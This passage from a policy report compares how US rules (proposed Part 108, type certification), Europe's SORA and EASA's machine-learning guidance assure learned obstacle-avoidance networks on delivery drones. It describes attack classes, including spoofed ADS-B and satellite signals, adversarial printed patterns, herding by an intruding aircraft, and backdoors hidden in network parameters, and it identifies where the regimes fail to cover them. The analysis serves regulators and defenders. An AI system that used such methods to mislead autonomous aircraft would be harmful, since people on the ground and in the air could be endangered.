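The last row leaves a gap because a drone must give way to a helicopter without a beacon taking off from a small heliport, but outside Class B, Class C and Category 5 areas it needn't carry anything that can detect the helicopter. General Aviation News (2025) reports that drones would have to avoid airports and heliports, which makes such an encounter less likely, but a diverted drone may not avoid them.

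In most low-altitude airspace, a pilot whose aircraft has no beacon would have to see the drone and move out of its way. If a helicopter at 60 metres per second and a drone at 33 approach head-on, and the pilot first notices the drone at 500 metres, they would meet about five seconds later.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association opposes giving drones general priority over crewed aircraft without ADS-B and argues that right of way should continue to depend on how well each aircraft can manoeuvre (AOPA, 2025). Other commenters objected that the detection equipment would be too expensive and that its safety benefit was unproven. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B on crewed aircraft below 500 feet but left this out because of the cost.

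When the FAA reopened the comment period, many groups supported portable beacons, according to AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*. AOPA still wanted drones to detect every crewed aircraft, including those without a beacon. Amazon reported that its drones had detected and avoided crewed aircraft in service. This supports the claim that onboard detection is practical, although the report comes from a company that already has such a system.

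The dispute is mostly about aircraft that don't broadcast their positions, but false broadcasts are a problem too. The proposal would require drones to give way to broadcasting aircraft everywhere, but in most airspace it wouldn't require a second sensor that could check whether a broadcast is true. An attacker could therefore exploit the requirement by transmitting false positions to make drones give way.

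The FAA's seven questions in the reopened comment period include whether a beacon can warn its user of a fault and whether it can keep the user anonymous. None covers how a drone would verify that a broadcast is genuine. The FAA also wants technology that would let drones and other aircraft communicate in both directions, but GAO found that the agency hadn't identified the specific actions needed to develop it.

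### Traffic services and human supervision

Operators would use automated data service providers to keep drones apart. These companies handle flight planning, tracking and conflicts between flights, and a new Part 146 would govern them. The Experimental Aircraft Association, a pilots' group, calls the system "strictly a drone-to-drone service" and points out that it isn't compatible with air traffic control, according to General Aviation News.

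Providers would have to protect their networks against intruders and tell the FAA about unauthorised access or unscheduled outages. These measures make it harder to alter a drone's position report in transit, but they don't help if spoofing has already made the position wrong.

A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft and could monitor several at once, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. The coordinator would send simple commands through an automated system instead of flying the drone by hand. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups told the FAA this leaves too little room for manual control.

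Manual control saved the drone at White Sands, but it would help a coordinator miles away only if the coordinator had a live camera view or other independent evidence of the drone's location. Manual control would also give more power to anyone who took control of the coordinator's console.

### What the cybersecurity clause covers

Part 108 would require manufacturers to protect the drone's equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". The same term appears in the Wingcopter criteria and in *Airworthiness cybersecurity remotely piloted aircraft systems RPAS*, from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA. Whether the requirement covers sensor spoofing depends on how the FAA defines that term.

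The FAA (2024) took the definition in its proposal for large aircraft from RTCA, a US standards body. The definition covers human actions that could affect an aircraft through unauthorised access to its information or system interfaces, or by disrupting or altering them. It includes malware and the effects of outside systems on the aircraft. It excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming, as Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025) also notes.

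False satellite signals probably fall within this definition because they alter the information that reaches the receiver, unlike jamming, which blocks the real signal. A false ADS-B message fits for the same reason. A printed pattern or written sign is much harder to include, because the camera records a real object correctly and nobody interferes with the camera electronically. Herding a drone with a real aircraft involves no electronic interaction.

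A manufacturer could reasonably read the clause as requiring encryption, protected software and perhaps a defence against spoofing, but no testing of the camera. The FAA expects to accept standards similar to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework, according to Crowell & Moring. That framework helps organisations manage risks to their computer systems, but it doesn't specify how large a spoofed position error or how strange an image a flight controller should withstand.

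Operators would also have to report any cybersecurity incident that makes them lose control of a drone. Unlike today's accident rule, this would cover a harmless diversion, but operators would know to report it only if they recognised it as an attack. The report would be due within 96 hours of the incident, not of its discovery, so an operator who found evidence of spoofing a week later would already be late. Manufacturers would have ten days to report an identified hazard. Crowell & Moring notes that the proposal doesn't define "hazard" but considers it reasonable to read the term as including cybersecurity incidents.

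### Why conventional software assurance fits trained networks badly

The usual standard for software on crewed aircraft is RTCA's DO-178C, which EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes as ED-12C. Developers write requirements for the whole function, divide them into more detailed ones and write code for each. Reviewers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. This reveals missing functions and code that no requirement calls for.

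If a drone is required to turn away from any obstacle within 30 metres, a reviewer of hand-written software can find the line that compares the distance with 30 and the line that commands the turn. In a network with a million parameters, the same behaviour may depend on thousands of them, each of which also affects the response to other obstacles. A reviewer can't identify which parameters implement the requirement or which serve no legitimate purpose, so a backdoor can remain in the network even when the surrounding code is correct.

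DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For the most critical software, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. These measures work well when different situations run different lines of code. A typical neural network runs the same few lines repeatedly, multiplying numbers, adding them and replacing negative results with zero. Processing one camera image usually executes all of these lines, including both outcomes of the comparison with zero. A developer could therefore report complete coverage after a single test, although nearly all the network's behaviour depends on its parameters.

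The requirements for a learned detector can be incomplete. An engineer can specify a distance of 30 metres exactly but can't list every arrangement of pixels that represents a cable, so the training images largely serve as the requirement. If few of them show thin cables at dusk, the developer has in effect left out part of the task, and reviewing the code won't reveal the omission.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, acknowledges that systems that get their abilities from learning present a new challenge. It distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. Evidence about a learning system could be out of date by the next delivery. The FAA plans to start with simpler, lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where possible. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance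 methods, so it doesn't give manufacturers a test to pass.

The main standard in preparation is a joint project of the engineering body SAE, which calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, which calls it ED-324. It is meant to extend existing development processes to machine learning by setting requirements for the data and the trained model as well as the code. The first edition, still in draft in 2025, concentrates on networks trained before installation by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. Even when final, this edition would not cover the policies trained by reinforcement learning that many of the attack experiments used.

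### SORA in Europe

A company that wants to deliver by drone in Europe normally assesses the flight with SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed SORA, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted it. The method combines the risk to people on the ground with the risk of meeting other aircraft, then assigns an assurance level from I to VI. A higher level requires stronger evidence about the drone, its maintenance and its crew.

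For example, version 2.5 of the method gives a ground risk of 6 to a drone up to 3 metres across, flying at up to 35 metres per second over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. A parachute that meets certain conditions can lower this to 5, which reduces the assurance level from V to IV if other aircraft are rare there. EASA generally requires a type certificate at level V but accepts a more limited design verification at level IV, so the parachute can make approval much easier.

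SORA bases ground risk on how many people are normally below the drone. It has no separate figure for the chance that an attacker will choose the busiest place within reach, so the reduction in ground risk for the parachute may be too large in a hijacking.

SORA sets targets for detect and avoid as a ratio:

risk ratio = collision risk with the system / collision risk without it

The limit on the ratio of collisions with an avoidance system to collisions without it is 0.66 where the air risk is fairly low, 0.33 where it is medium and 0.1 where it is high. A limit of 0.33 means that the system must prevent at least two-thirds of the collisions that would otherwise happen. Developers usually estimate the ratio by simulating many encounters with ordinary traffic, so a system could meet the limit and still let an intruding aircraft herd the drone.

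One of SORA's safety objectives requires outside services, including satellite navigation, to be good enough for the planned flight. A separate Cyber Safety Extension adds protection against deliberate interference. Together they give reason to examine spoofing, but SORA was designed for drones in general, so it doesn't include a test of how a trained network responds to misleading images.

### EASA's guidance on machine learning

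EASA has described the evidence needed for learned functions in more detail than the FAA has. Its 2024 concept paper sets out a process called learning assurance. The developer first defines the operating domain, the conditions in which the network will operate, such as the range of light levels, heights and obstacle types. The developer then shows that the training and test data represent those conditions, that the network performs well on data it hasn't seen, and that it remains stable when its inputs change slightly. Finally, the developer compares the version installed on the aircraft with the version produced by training.

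The paper also calls for developers to identify security risks specific to machine learning, such as tampered training data and adversarial perturbations. It therefore covers much of what the FAA's electronic definition leaves out about cameras. It doesn't set one perturbation size that every network must withstand, because the appropriate size depends on the function.

In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this guidance into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in certified drones to aviation law, so EASA's specifications would affect these drones more directly than the Act would.

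The proposal covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, but leaves reinforcement learning for later. It also covers only AI that assists people or works in a team with them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. It would therefore probably exclude a learned controller that flies a delivery drone while one supervisor watches several aircraft, even if the controller was trained by a method the proposal covers.

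### One obstacle-avoidance network under each regime

Suppose a 38-kilogram drone makes deliveries in suburbs. A company has used supervised learning to train the drone's network to recognise cables, trees and cranes in depth images. When the network detects one, a fixed rule moves the drone sideways.

| Regime | Main evidence for the network |
|---|---|
| US exemption | A description of the function, proposed operating limits and any demonstration that the FAA considers necessary |
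| US type certificate | Software tests, a record of changes, flight hours without serious failures, and a test of obstacle avoidance if the company seeks approval for it |
| Part 108, as proposed | Tests against an accepted industry standard, operating limits and a declaration of compliance |
| SORA | Evidence of safe design and operation, as strong as the assigned level requires |
| EASA's machine-learning guidance | A defined operating domain, representative data, results on unseen data, stability tests and a check of the installed network |

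EASA's guidance is the most likely to expose a shortage of thin cables in the training data, because the company would have to compare its data with the conditions in which the drone will fly. The flight hours for a US type certificate would expose the problem only if the test routes contained such cables. Neither kind of evidence replaces the other, since a drone whose network was trained on excellent data can still fail because a camera overheats or the drone reacts too slowly.

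If the company replaced this network with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, US requirements might barely change. In Europe, EASA's first proposal would not cover the policy. The company could use a trusted monitor to supervise the learned part, as ASTM's F3269 framework allows, and focus its evidence on the monitor.

The next table shows whether each regime covers deliberate deception. "Covered" means the requirements or guidance address that kind of attack directly, and "implied" means general wording probably includes it. The table omits the exemption route because its conditions differ from case to case.

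| Regime | False satellite signal | Printed pattern or written sign | Real aircraft that herds the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US type certificate | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Part 108, as proposed | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| SORA with its cyber extension | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| EASA's machine-learning guidance | Implied | Covered for adversarial patterns, implied for signs | Absent |

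None of these regimes covers herding, because they assess avoidance by collisions and security by interference, and herding involves neither. A regulator could close this gap by limiting how far or how long avoidance may take a drone off its route, and by requiring tests against an intruder that follows the drone. The manufacturer could show that a drone stays within the limit without explaining its individual decisions, whether it uses a learned policy or fixed tables.
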